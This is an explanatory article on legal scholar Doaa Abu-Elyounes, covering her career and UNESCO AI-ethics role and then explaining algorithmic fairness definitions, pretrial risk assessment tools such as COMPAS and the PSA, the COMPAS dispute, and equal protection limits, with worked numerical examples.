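# Doaa Abu-Elyounes on algorithmic fairness in criminal justice and UNESCO's AI ethics work

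## Who Doaa Abu-Elyounes is and what her work addresses

Doaa Abu-Elyounes is a legal scholar who studies how courts and public agencies use algorithms. She later worked on the ethics of artificial intelligence at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Her academic writing is mostly about American criminal courts, where judges deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial can often consult a computed risk score, and about welfare agencies that use automated systems to look for fraud. In both settings, she asks what a general legal requirement, such as fairness or human review, means when an official has to apply it to a particular kind of decision.

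Her name appears as "Doaa Abu Elyounes", without the hyphen, on most of her articles and talks, and as "Doa A. Elyounes" on a 2021 article. Anyone searching a catalogue for her work needs to try both of these spellings as well as "Doaa Abu-Elyounes".

### Career and publications

Abu-Elyounes earned a bachelor's degree in law and a master's in law and technology at the University of Haifa in Israel. She then clerked at the Supreme Court of Israel and advised the Director General of the Israeli Ministry of Justice. She also earned an LL.M. at Harvard Law School and stayed for the S.J.D., Harvard's research doctorate in law. A biography from her doctoral years describes her as a fellow of the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's institute for research on the internet and society. At the time, she was studying how AI affects criminal justice and what legal framework would suit it.

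Her biographies give no years for these steps, so this chronology relies on dated work. In February 2021 the center carried an English translation of an op-ed she had written for *Globes*, an Israeli business newspaper. The Dutch government had resigned the month before, after its tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. In *Why the resignation of the Dutch government is a good reminder*, Abu Elyounes (2021) wrote that the affair showed why algorithms that influence people's lives need high standards of transparency and supervision, which help the public hold to account the people who choose to adopt an algorithm. On 9 November 2021 she spoke at an online conference on AI in consumer finance, and her slides, *Algorithmic Fairness and Algorithmic Explainability in Finance*, list her affiliations as the Berkman Klein Center and the École Normale Supérieure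 in Paris.

Those slides do not mention UNESCO. Two weeks later, on 23 November 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which she later helped carry out. The timing suggests that she joined after the states had settled the wording, though a missing affiliation on a title slide is weak evidence. Before UNESCO, she consulted on AI regulation for the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that compares and coordinates their policies. A speaker biography from WISE, an education forum based in Qatar, describes her as a postdoctoral researcher at the École Normale Supérieure while she was already working at UNESCO.

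Her profile at the Berkman Klein Center, where she remains an affiliated researcher, is the fullest account of her UNESCO role. According to the profile, she is Program Specialist for Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and leads the implementation of the Recommendation among different stakeholders. It also lists an adjunct professorship at ENS Paris-Saclay, which is separate from the Paris school despite the shared name. The profile is in the present tense but undated, so it is uncertain whether she still holds the UNESCO post in December 2026.

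Three law review articles contain most of her scholarly argument:

- *Contextual Fairness* (2020), in the *University of Illinois Journal of Law, Technology & Policy*, argues that the right definition of fairness depends on the legal and policy setting.
- *Bail or Jail?* (2020), in Columbia's *Science and Technology Law Review*, examines the seven most common pretrial risk tools and finds that those with a machine-learning component differ less from the older statistical kind than public debate suggests.
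- *Computer Says No!* (2021), in the *Vanderbilt Journal of Entertainment and Technology Law*, compares welfare fraud algorithms in Michigan and the Netherlands to work out what a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in or reviews an automated decision, should actually do.

These articles are her own work and do not state UNESCO policy. The Recommendation is an agreement among governments, and helping to apply it does not make any of it her personal view.

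Abu-Elyounes's scholarship and her job both involve a question described in her Berkman Klein profile, which is how general principles such as fairness and transparency can be "interpreted in the context of the policy domain they are implemented in". In her finance slides, she discusses algorithms that are easy to explain, which people tend to regard as fairer but less accurate than opaque ones. She argues that the domain should determine how much interpretability to require, so no single level will suit a bank, a court and a hospital. The same difficulty arises on a larger scale at UNESCO, because the Recommendation addresses whole governments, and someone in each country has to work out what its principles require of a particular benefits office or school system.

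### What a judge decides before trial

She has studied the pretrial stage most closely. This is the period between arrest and trial, when a court decides whether to release or detain a defendant. The defendant is still legally innocent, and the judge does not rule on guilt or impose a sentence. The judge mainly considers whether the defendant will return to court and whether he or she will commit a crime in the meantime.

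Besides ordering detention, a judge can release a defendant on just a promise to return, attach conditions such as regular check-ins, or set money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail. For someone who cannot raise the money, a bail order has much the same effect as a detention order. In recent decades, American judges have given more weight to the risk of new crimes, and they have relied more on money bail and less on release without financial conditions.

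The hearing therefore depends on a forecast. American courts have used algorithms to assess defendants before trial since at least the 1970s, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* (2025). By 2020, Abu Elyounes had counted about sixty risk assessment tools across the whole criminal justice system. A pretrial risk assessment tool uses recorded factors to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or face rearrest. Supporters hope such tools will summarize the relevant information more efficiently than a human brain can and remove human bias from the decision, while opponents fear they will reinforce that bias in the name of science.

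### How recorded factors become a score

*Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, from the US National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), describes pretrial risk assessment tools as essentially mathematical recipes for sorting people into risk categories. Some tools rely on clinical interviews, but the ones at issue here are actuarial, meaning they rely on statistics about past cases, as an insurer's premiums do.

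Building one starts with a choice of outcome. The developer might pick a missed court date, a new arrest, or either of the two. The developer then gathers records of past defendants whom courts released, since only a person at liberty can miss a hearing or commit a crime in the community. Each record has a set of factors known at the time of the hearing, such as age or earlier convictions, and a note of what happened afterwards. A statistical procedure then looks for the weights that best link the factors to the outcome. In logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes that either happen or do not, the relation has this form:

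log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability of the outcome, each x is a recorded factor, and each b is that factor's weight, estimated from past data. A positive weight raises the estimated risk, and a negative one lowers it. Machine-learning methods don't have to give each factor one fixed weight, so a prior arrest, for example, might count for more in a young defendant than in an old one. Abu Elyounes sees a possible benefit in this, because such methods can "zoom in" on the details of an individual case.

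Developers often round the weights to whole points that court staff can add up by hand. Suppose a hypothetical tool gives two points to a defendant under 23, two for a missed court date, one for another pending charge and one for a prior conviction. A 21-year-old who once missed a hearing and has no other record scores four. A 40-year-old with one old conviction scores one. If the designers set zero and one as low risk, two and three as medium, and four or more as high, the judge sees the first defendant rated as high risk and the second as low.

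Many real tools contain only five to ten items, as the American Jail Association points out in *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment* (2023). In the three most common tools, most items are static, meaning they measure things about defendants that cannot change over time, such as criminal history. A defendant who has found work and stopped drinking since the last arrest may therefore get the same score as before. Short tools are cheap to run, so agencies are tempted to adopt one that another jurisdiction built. But a tool loses accuracy when the laws, local practices and people differ from those in the original data, which the American Jail Association calls predictive shrinkage.

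The wording of the items also matters. In the invented tool, someone who missed one hearing gets the same two points as someone who missed six, because the question allows only yes or no. *Bail or Jail?* recommends spelling out each factor in detail and offering more than two possible answers. Abu-Elyounes thinks this would improve both regression and machine-learning tools.

Two steps in the process are matters of policy, even though they look technical from outside. Designers choose the score at which "high risk" begins, because the data do not fix it. Someone must also decide what a judge should do with each risk category, as happened in Kentucky. Judges there already had a prediction of pretrial misconduct for each case, Albright explains, but no recommendation came with it until June 2011. A new policy then advised them not to set money bail when the predicted risk was low or moderate.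 The state could have used the same predictions and limited that advice to low-risk cases.

### Base rates and the two kinds of error

All tools of this sort make mistakes, and most of the dispute about fairness concerns which people those mistakes affect. The starting point is the base rate, the share of a group in which the predicted outcome occurs. If 200 of every 1,000 defendants would miss court or be rearrested after release, the base rate is 20 percent.

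Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tool labels each of those 1,000 people high risk or low risk. There are four possible results.

| | Would miss court or face rearrest (200) | Would do neither (800) |
|---|---|---|
| **Classed as high risk (300)** | True positive: 120 | False positive: 180 |
| **Classed as low risk (700)** | False negative: 80 | True negative: 620 |

A false positive is a person classed as high risk who would not have missed court or been rearrested. A false negative is a person classed as low risk who does miss court or is rearrested. The false positive rate here is 180 out of 800, or 22.5 percent, and the false negative rate is 80 out of 200, or 40 percent. People can easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of high-risk labels that are wrong, which is 180 out of 300, or 60 percent. Both figures are correct and describe the same 180 people, but a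 defender of the tool will tend to quote the 22.5 percent and a critic the 60 percent.

The same high-risk label can stand for quite different probabilities in two groups with different base rates, even if the tool's error rates are identical. If a second group of 1,000 defendants has a base rate of 40 percent and the tool makes errors at the same two rates, it classes 375 people as high risk. Of these, 240, or 64 percent, would miss court or face rearrest, compared with 40 percent of those classed as high risk in the first group. Much of the conflict between rival definitions of fairness comes from this difference.

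Measured base rates also reflect policing, because court records show arrests, and arrests depend partly on where the police patrol and whom they stop. A group under heavier policing can have a higher recorded rate of rearrest than another group whose members commit the same number of offenses.

In practice, nobody can fill in the whole table. A judge's mistake is plain when a released defendant disappears, but nothing reveals the mistake of detaining someone who would have returned to court. The Minneapolis Fed notes the same problem in lending, where a bank sees which loans went unpaid but never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. Judges and officials therefore hear much more about false negatives than false positives, which gives a cautious judge a reason to detain. The tools are also harder to check, because the number of false positives among detained people can only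 be estimated.

Moving the cut-off trades one kind of error for the other. If the designers raise the score at which "high risk" begins, fewer harmless people fall into the category, but more people who do pose a risk are left out. Lowering the score does the reverse. In her finance slides, Abu Elyounes treats the balance as a question for society and asks what error rate people are willing to tolerate. For lending, she contrasts a utilitarian approach, which protects financial institutions from failure, with an egalitarian one, which aims at equal access to credit. A balance that is tolerable in lending may not be tolerable in a bail court, where a false positive can put an innocent person in jail for weeks and a false negative can mean a new victim or a trial that cannot go ahead.

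## Which definition of fairness fits which decision

Computer scientists have written dozens of mathematical definitions of fairness, and a tool that meets one often fails another. In *Contextual Fairness* (2020), Abu-Elyounes argues that the legal and policy setting should determine which one applies. Her November 2021 slides on finance outline the scheme and refer readers to the article for details. In them, she sorts the definitions into individual fairness, group fairness and causal reasoning, and pairs each family with an idea from American law. She explains the definitions in words, without formulas, and mostly as they apply to lending.

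In a dissertation summary on Harvard Law School's *Doaa Abu Elyounes* page, last updated in March 2017, she was already arguing as a doctoral student that police should not use every data technique against every category of crime. She wrote that terrorism and drug possession for personal use call for different treatment. In her later work, the definition of fairness also varies with the setting.

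The standard formulas use these symbols, defined here for the pretrial stage. Y is 1 if a released defendant would miss court or be rearrested ("reoffend", for short) and 0 otherwise. Ŷ is the tool's label, 1 for high risk and 0 for low. S is the score used to assign the label, A is the defendant's group, and X stands for the other recorded factors. P(Y = 1 ∣ A = a) is the share of people in group a who would reoffend.

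### Individual fairness

The simplest definition, which Abu-Elyounes calls the unaware approach, leaves the protected trait out of the model, so that Ŷ = f(X). Two defendants with the same recorded factors get the same label whatever their race. Abu-Elyounes pairs this approach with colorblindness, a reading of the Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection clause under which government should not take race into account. In her view, colorblindness worked neither legally nor computationally.

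Leaving a trait such as race out of an algorithm does not remove all the information it carries, because other factors, such as an address, can stand in for it. Leaving a trait out can also hurt the people it was supposed to protect. Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, quote the researcher Nicol Turner Lee on risk tools that ignore gender. If women reoffend less often than men with the same record, such a tool overstates the risk for women, and judges may detain women who are no more dangerous than the men they release.

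The other version is fairness through awareness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012. It requires that similarly situated people receive similar treatment:

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

Here d is the difference between two people for the purpose of the decision, and D is the difference between the treatments they receive, M(x) and M(x′). The treatments must not differ by more than the people do. Choosing d is difficult because someone must put a number on how different a 19-year-old who missed one hearing is from a 40-year-old who did the same. Abu Elyounes identifies this metric as a problem and adds that regulation "by its nature seeks to differentiate".

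She does not say in her slides where individual fairness still works. It seems best suited to decisions for which the law already lists all the relevant facts, such as eligibility for a benefit with an income limit, rather than bail decisions, for which judges have no such list.

### Group fairness

Group definitions of fairness compare statistics across groups. Abu Elyounes writes that they account for how different circumstances lead groups to react differently to the same situation. They include the protected trait in the calculation and focus on outcomes, and she treats them as the legal equivalent of affirmative action.

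Her first example, decoupling, is a way of building a tool in which developers train a separate model for each group, possibly with different predictors. COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool that many American courts use, has separate versions for men and women. This can correct scores that overstate women's risk, but Abu Elyounes asks whether the public would accept a separate algorithm for minorities. The other five definitions are tests that anyone with the right data can run on a finished tool.

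| Definition | What must be equal across groups | Meaning at a bail hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A) | The same share of each group gets a high-risk label |
| Conditional statistical parity | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ L, A) | The shares match among people with the same legitimate factors L, such as charge and record |
| Equal opportunity | P(Ŷ = 0 ∣ Y = 0, A) | People who would not reoffend have the same chance of a low-risk label |
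| Equalized odds | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 0, A) and P(Ŷ = 0 ∣ Y = 1, A) | The false positive rates match, and so do the false negative rates |
| Calibration | P(Y = 1 ∣ S = s, A), for every score s | A given score means the same probability of reoffending |

Abu-Elyounes objects that statistical parity ignores differences in base rates. Bambauer and Zarsky expect that if courts had to detain equal proportions of Black and white arrestees, a larger share of the released Black arrestees would be rearrested. Parity makes more sense where officials distrust the recorded base rates, for example because of uneven policing. Conditional statistical parity depends on which factors count as legitimate, the set L. It is the same as statistical parity if L is empty and comes close to the unaware approach if L contains every recorded factor.

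Equal opportunity protects people who qualify for a desirable outcome, such as a loan or release by a bail court. Abu-Elyounes objects that it ignores disparities among people the tool will class as high risk. Equalized odds covers both false positives and false negatives, which she considers hard to achieve. Her slides also call it "equal accuracy", but the two can differ, since a tool can be equally accurate for two groups while one group gets most of the false positives.

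Abu-Elyounes values calibration because it gives probabilities a meaning and helps maintain trust in the algorithm. Without it, a judge would need to know a defendant's group to interpret the score.

The line between the first two families, individual and group fairness, may be less sharp than the scheme implies. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that they do not fundamentally conflict. For example, a metric that accounted for heavier policing could treat two defendants with different arrest records as similar. Individual fairness would then support much the same correction as a group measure.

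### Causal reasoning

The third family addresses the problem that a model may rely on factors that accompany the outcome without causing it. Abu Elyounes connects this family with due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the state takes away someone's liberty. A defendant can hardly contest a score if nobody can explain why a factor raised it. In the strict version, developers include only factors that directly cause the outcome.

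Counterfactual fairness compares each person with an imagined version of the same person in another group:

P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y ∣ X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←b} = y ∣ X = x, A = a)

The arrow means "had the group been". Anthis and Veitch (2023) point out in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* that this standard is intuitive, but nobody can observe the counterfactual directly. If a Black defendant had been white, he might have grown up on another street and had fewer arrests. An analyst must decide which of those facts to change along with his race, and that choice can determine whether the tool passes. Group measures are less intuitive but easier to observe.

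### Why a tool cannot pass every test

Abu Elyounes cites a 2017 paper by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova for the result that no tool can satisfy all notions of fairness at once. In an invented example, two groups have 1,000 defendants each, and half of group A and a fifth of group B would reoffend. The tool flags 60 percent of future reoffenders in each group, and 60 percent of the people it flags in each group would reoffend. It therefore wrongly flags 40 percent of the people in group A who would not reoffend, but only 10 percent of those in group B.

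| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Classed as high risk | 500 | 200 |
| High risk and would reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| High risk but would not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Would not reoffend, in total | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, but people in group A who would not reoffend are four times as likely to get one as those in the other group. The tool therefore fails equalized odds. It also fails equal opportunity if release is the desirable outcome. A developer who coded "would reoffend" as the positive result could instead report equal true positive rates of 60 percent and claim that the tool meets equal opportunity.

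The false positive rates have to differ, because the four quantities are linked. Let p be the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) the share of high-risk labels that are correct, and FPR and FNR the two error rates. Correctly flagged people make up p(1 − FNR) of a group, and for each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people flagged wrongly. Dividing the wrong flags by the share who would not reoffend gives:

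FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The second and third terms are the same for both groups here, and their product is 0.4. The first term is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so the FPRs are 40 and 10 percent. If two groups have equal PPV and equal FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ, as long as the tool flags some people correctly and some wrongly.

Equal PPV is weaker than calibration because it covers only the high-risk label, while calibration must hold for every score. In the example, the high-risk label means the same thing in both groups, but 40 percent of the people classed as low risk in group A would reoffend (200 of 500), compared with 10 percent in group B (80 of 800).

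Requiring full calibration makes the conflict with equalized odds even harder to avoid. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, gives only two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates, and both are very rare.

### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016, ProPublica reported on COMPAS risk scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with no arrest in the two years after scoring, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, which made the tool, and several academics replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Green calls ProPublica's standard separation, which corresponds to equalized odds, and Northpointe's standard sufficiency, which corresponds to calibration. Both sides could be right about the numbers. They disagreed about whether people with the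 same eventual outcome or people with the same predicted risk should be treated alike.

Bambauer and Zarsky attribute the racial harm to what courts might do with the scores. ProPublica assumed in its comparison that judges would detain everyone with a middle or high score. In a New York study of COMPAS, 28 to 64 percent of people with scores from 5 to 10 reoffended within two years, so most people near the middle of the scale did not. Black defendants in Broward County were more likely than white defendants to have those middle scores.

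Bambauer and Zarsky suggest a graduated response, with release for scores up to 4, bail for 5 and 6, electronic monitoring for 7 and 8, and detention only for 9 and 10. Most false positives would then no longer lead to jail. But their example is too optimistic about money bail, because a defendant who cannot pay stays in jail. The graduated response would work better if the middle scores led to court reminders or check-ins.

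### What equal protection law allows

American law limits which definitions of fairness can be used, and the limits have tightened since Abu-Elyounes paired group fairness with affirmative action. *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* distinguishes anticlassification, which bars officials from sorting people by race for any purpose, from antisubordination, which gives more weight to a policy's effect on a disadvantaged group. A public university that automatically gives 20 of 100 admission points to underrepresented minorities violates anticlassification but not necessarily antisubordination. Abu-Elyounes's pairing of equal protection with colorblindness reflects anticlassification, while many group measures need antisubordination.

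The Supreme Court has moved toward restricting race-conscious decisions, even when they are meant to reduce racial disparities. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a fire department abandoned a promotion test because the results would have favored white and Hispanic candidates. The Court held that this was unlawful race-based treatment under federal employment law, because the department lacked strong evidence that using the test would have made it liable for discrimination. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions. Bambauer and Zarsky conclude that courts could strike down a government algorithm adjusted to remove group disparities from otherwise unbiased predictions. Alice Xiang had already warned in a post for the Partnership on AI that judges would probably view many algorithmic fairness techniques with suspicion.

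In the worked example, officials could lower group A's false positive rate by raising the cut-off for that group alone. If the groups are races, two defendants with identical scores could then get different labels because of race, and courts are most likely to reject that kind of rule. Courts review distinctions by sex somewhat less strictly, so a separate COMPAS scale for women is more likely to survive a legal challenge than one for a racial minority. Using race to audit a tool after the fact carries much less legal risk than using it to set a defendant's label.

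Race-conscious remedies are still sometimes allowed when they target specific, identified discrimination. An agency relying on that exception would need to show what caused a disparity, and causal methods suit that task better than comparing error rates. Even where judges interpret due process or equal protection in a way that supports a technical criterion, lawmakers still have to turn it into a rule an agency can apply.

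### Whether context can settle the choice

The setting can therefore rule out some definitions, and there are good reasons to doubt that one measure could suit every setting. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* compares three measures with three egalitarian ideals and finds that no measure always matches any of the ideals. In an example from medicine, Bambauer and Zarsky describe a review that criticized one set of cardiac risk scores for disproportionately assigning Black patients to lower-risk options and another for doing the opposite. Both criticisms can be sound, because a high-risk rating may give a patient access to one treatment and rule out another.

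Even a developer who knows the setting in detail may not know which definition to choose. A false positive is the worse error for an arrested person, while a false negative is worse for someone a released defendant might attack. Bambauer and Zarsky point out that ProPublica's findings look different from the victim's side. Because most violent crime happens within racial groups, a tool that more often wrongly clears white defendants leaves white victims less protected. The arrestee and the potential victim are part of the same case, under the same law. Officials can tell from the context who will suffer from each error, but they must still decide how much each person's suffering counts.

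In her slides, Abu Elyounes mostly divides up responsibility for choosing a definition of fairness. She says developers should clarify their approach to fairness and improve their social and cultural understanding, while policymakers should clarify the law, audit the tools and encourage different disciplines to work together. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify which definition a bail court should adopt.

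Researchers have tried to get the missing value judgments from the public. In *A Human-in-the-loop Framework*, Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2019) have people weigh the context and derive fairness notions from their judgments. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. They concluded that detention is justified only by an extremely high risk of serious crime, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose that much risk. If they are right, detaining people based on a risk score is unjustified even when the score's error rates are equal across groups.

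That result supports a broader criticism in Narayanan's *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025). He asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in it. He argues that jailing people for what they might do raises questions about what the state owes any defendant, which we cannot answer by comparing groups. He regards fairness metrics as at best diagnostics that may reveal discrimination in the wider system, never as constraints to satisfy. Abu-Elyounes's due process pairing goes beyond group comparisons, but most of the definitions in her scheme are comparative.

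Narayanan also draws on Charles Lindblom, a scholar of public administration who argued in 1959 that officials cannot rank their values in the abstract, that they discover what they prefer by choosing between particular policies, and that the ranking changes from one decision to the next. This supports Abu-Elyounes's case against a universal definition of fairness. But her advice that developers clarify their approach becomes harder to follow, because they may have to do so before anyone has seen the consequences.

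Green criticizes "formal" algorithmic fairness for judging one decision point in isolation, as when a college compares applicants' grades and ignores their unequal schools. He would instead reduce the social disparities that feed into a decision and the harm that follows from an unfavorable result. In the worked example, this would mean changing both the base rates and the penalty for a high-risk label. If group A's base rate fell to 20 percent, the conflict would disappear. If the label led to a ride to court instead of detention, 200 false positives would do little damage. A court can change the penalty fairly quickly, but base rates may take decades to change, and judges will be deciding cases in the meantime.

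Bambauer and Zarsky offer more concrete advice for officials who must choose now. They would first ask whether the decision needs to sort people at all, since a lottery or equal treatment can be better when the available measures are very noisy. At a bail hearing, that could mean releasing everyone charged with a minor offense on the same terms. If sorting is necessary, developers should fix any flaw they can without making the tool less fair in another way, compare the tool with human decisions, and document the remaining trade-offs. Unless a statute, regulation or precedent sets the priorities, Bambauer and Zarsky would accept almost any conscientious choice as "fair enough". They count accuracy as part of fairness, whereas Abu-Elyounes's slides present the two as competing goals.

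This standard is easier to defend for a private lender than for a court. In bail decisions, it could let a software company decide how many harmless people to jail to prevent one crime. Narayanan argues that technologists lack the authority to make such choices for the public sector, and that the debate belongs in democratic politics. A legislature could address much of his objection by setting the acceptable error rates itself and publishing its reasons. Developers would then build the tool to meet those rates.

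## Pretrial risk tools and the discretion of judges and officials

When Abu-Elyounes published *Bail or Jail?* in spring 2020, she thought news headlines warning that AI was sending people to jail were misleading. Most of the tools in American bail courts were short checklists, and she argued that blaming the technology distracted policymakers from injustice that had existed in the courts for decades. Her comparison of seven tools supports her description of the technology. Whether judges decide better with a risk score is harder to establish, and some of the best evidence on that came after her article.

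### Seven tools compared

Five of the tools rely on regression. The two with a machine-learning component are COMPAS and an algorithm by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which no court had adopted.

| Tool | Origin | Factors | Cases used to build it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA) | Federal courts | 11 | 565,178 | One score, 1–5 |
| Public Safety Assessment (PSA) | Arnold Foundation | 9 | Over 750,000 | Two scores, 1–6, and a violence flag |
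| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) | State of Virginia | 8 | 14,383 | One score, 1–6 |
| Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool (CPAT) | Colorado | 12 | 1,315 | One score, 1–4 |
| Ohio Pretrial Assessment Tool (PAT) | Ohio and the University of Cincinnati | 7 | 452 | One score, 0–9 |
| COMPAS pretrial scale | Northpointe | 8 | 2,831 | One score, 1–10 |
| Kleinberg algorithm | Academic researchers | 3 broad categories | About 750,000 | Likelihood of missing court |

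All seven tools use criminal history, and most add some mix of age, employment, housing and drug use. None of the developers let machine learning choose the factors, not even Kleinberg's group, though their algorithm automatically set the age cutoffs for grouping defendants, which is laborious with regression. Abu Elyounes sees these as differences of degree, which a judge who receives a score between 1 and 10 may not notice.

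She also distinguishes secrecy from complexity. COMPAS scores are the hardest to challenge because, she says, Northpointe refuses to publish its calculations, and a company could keep a simple regression formula just as secret. The other tools have detailed public manuals that a defense lawyer can use to look for scoring errors. She would accept a secret tool only if it performed significantly better than open ones, and nobody had shown that COMPAS did. One research team matched COMPAS's accuracy with a short list of readable rules based only on the current charge, gender, age and number of prior offenses.

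The two kinds of tool were therefore more alike than different in 2020, but this is little evidence about machine learning in general. One of Abu-Elyounes's two examples was a trade secret, and the other had never been used in court. She expected later tools to let the algorithm pick the factors, which would make the two kinds differ much more. For example, she imagined an algorithm picking tattoos as a good predictor. As a safeguard, she proposes publishing the factors so that experts and affected communities can object to them.

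Her view of explainability seems to have become stricter over time. She gave an earlier talk at the Berkman Klein Center, when she was comparing only four of the tools. According to a live-blogged paraphrase on Joho the Blog, she was prepared to give up a full explanation of each score if a tool used few factors and was much more accurate than existing methods, because bail hearings are short and judges rarely explain themselves anyway. In the article, she writes that the pretrial stage needs more explainability than other policy areas do, because judges must defend their decisions and defendants need grounds for appeal. The blogger warned readers about bad paraphrasing, so part of the contrast may come from the notes.

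### From a criminal record to a recommendation

The PSA is the easiest tool to follow because the Arnold Foundation, a private philanthropy, publishes its formula. Court staff can complete it without an interview, using nine facts from the records: the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, any pending charge, prior misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions, hearings missed in the last two years, hearings missed before that, and any past sentence of incarceration.

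Suppose a 21-year-old is charged with shoplifting, has another case pending, missed one hearing last year and has no convictions. On the failure-to-appear scale, the pending case adds one point and the missed hearing adds two. The formula converts these three points into a score of 4 out of 6. On the scale for new arrests, the defendant gets two points for being under 23, three for the pending case and one for the missed hearing. These six points also convert to a 4. The pending case adds one point toward the violence flag, which requires four points, so the defendant is not flagged.

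The formula only produces the scores. Each jurisdiction decides how to turn them into advice, so a pair of 4s could mean text reminders in one county and weekly check-ins in another. Virginia, for example, uses a grid called the Praxis with its own tool. An officer looks up the defendant's score and most serious charge on the grid to find the recommendation, which can be release, release with monitoring, one of three levels of supervision, or detention. If one of the charges is for failure to appear, the recommendation becomes one level more severe. A Virginia study found that judges who used the Praxis released defendants 1.9 times as often as judges who did not.

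Researchers usually measure the accuracy of such scores by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defendant who got into trouble after release had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The PTRA's AUC was between 0.67 and 0.73 in a study of 85,369 federal defendants. The PSA's was between 0.64 and 0.66 in a 2018 Kentucky study, whose researchers called it "good" compared with other risk tools. That is a modest standard, since a tool with an AUC of 0.65 ranks about a third of such pairs in the wrong order.

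### What she would change

Abu Elyounes wants every jurisdiction to test a tool on its own defendants and keep testing it. In one survey, 39 percent of agencies with a pretrial tool had taken it from elsewhere, and only a quarter of those had validated it locally. Predictors also go out of date. About twenty years earlier, having a landline at home was a good sign that a New York defendant would come to court, but that is unlikely to be true now that people carry cellphones.

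A risk tool's average accuracy can hide differences between racial groups. A 2018 study in Ohio found that the state's tool predicted new arrests fairly well for white defendants, but found no significant link between risk level and rearrest for non-white defendants. Non-white defendants rated low-risk had a higher rate of new convictions than those rated moderate-risk. Virginia found a similar problem in its own tool, where living at the same address for less than a year did not predict misconduct for Black defendants or for women. The state replaced that question with one about active community supervision. R Street Institute (2023), a Washington think tank, lists a 2022 study that rated both later versions of the Virginia tool as good or better.

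She also asks for better data, not just more of it. The PSA's 750,000 cases came from over 300 jurisdictions that had recorded different things. Old records are also a problem. States had enacted more than 500 pretrial laws since 2012, so a tool built on earlier cases may predict behavior under rules that no longer exist. She is especially wary of arrests that never led to a conviction. Police need far less evidence to arrest someone than prosecutors need to convict, so prejudice can more easily affect the record. She suggests adding data from the national survey of crime victims, which does not depend on whom the police arrest.

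Abu-Elyounes's most practical recommendation is to score the risk of missing court separately from the risk of a new crime. Four of the seven tools combine the two, although courts can respond to them in different ways. The law also demands stronger evidence to detain someone as dangerous than as a flight risk. With separate scores, a judge would have to explain why a defendant with a low risk of new crime has to stay in jail.

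Even the risk of missing court covers very different defendants, and none of the seven tools distinguishes between them. One defendant leaves the country to escape a sentence, while another can't afford the bus or would lose a job by taking the morning off. Text reminders and travel vouchers may be enough for the second, and Abu-Elyounes cites research showing that texts work much better than mailed postcards.

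More detailed answers than yes or no would help with some of this. The federal tool records only whether a defendant has a job, while the revised Virginia tool does not penalize students, retirees or people who care for a family member. The federal tool also gives credit for owning or buying a home but none for renting. With so few questions, one crude answer can move a defendant into a higher risk category.

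A drawback of more detailed questions is that somebody has to interpret the answers. Colorado asks defendants whether they have ever had a "problem" with alcohol but doesn't define the word. When researchers gave Ohio staff four invented cases to score, the staff agreed on 87 percent of the answers on average, but on less than 80 percent for employment and severe drug problems. Clear definitions in the manual would reduce such disagreement, and Abu Elyounes also wants mandatory training for officers and judges. Otherwise, a finer scale could move discretion from the judge to the officer who fills in the form, where it is much harder to see.

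### What judges do with the scores

In *Bail or Jail?*, Abu Elyounes cites a study by Kleinberg's group, which used New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. The group estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent with no change in the detention rate, or reduce detention by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. Both figures match the original paper, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. But they come from a simulation, and "crime" in the main New York analysis means failure to appear, the only risk that judges there may consider.

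The researchers call the missing outcomes of detained defendants the selective labels problem. Abu-Elyounes uses the phrase differently, for the hard-to-measure impressions that distract judges. One of the researchers' checks relied on New York's near-random assignment of cases, which gives strict and lenient judges similar defendants. They started with the people lenient judges had released and had the algorithm choose more of them to detain, until as many were detained as under the strict judges. The algorithm's choices prevented more missed hearings than the strict judges' own choices. This is good evidence that judges rank defendants poorly, but the simulation assumes that judges always follow the algorithm, which real judges do not do.

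Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied what happens when bail judges override an algorithm. They used differences between judges with comparable cases to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10 percent did better.

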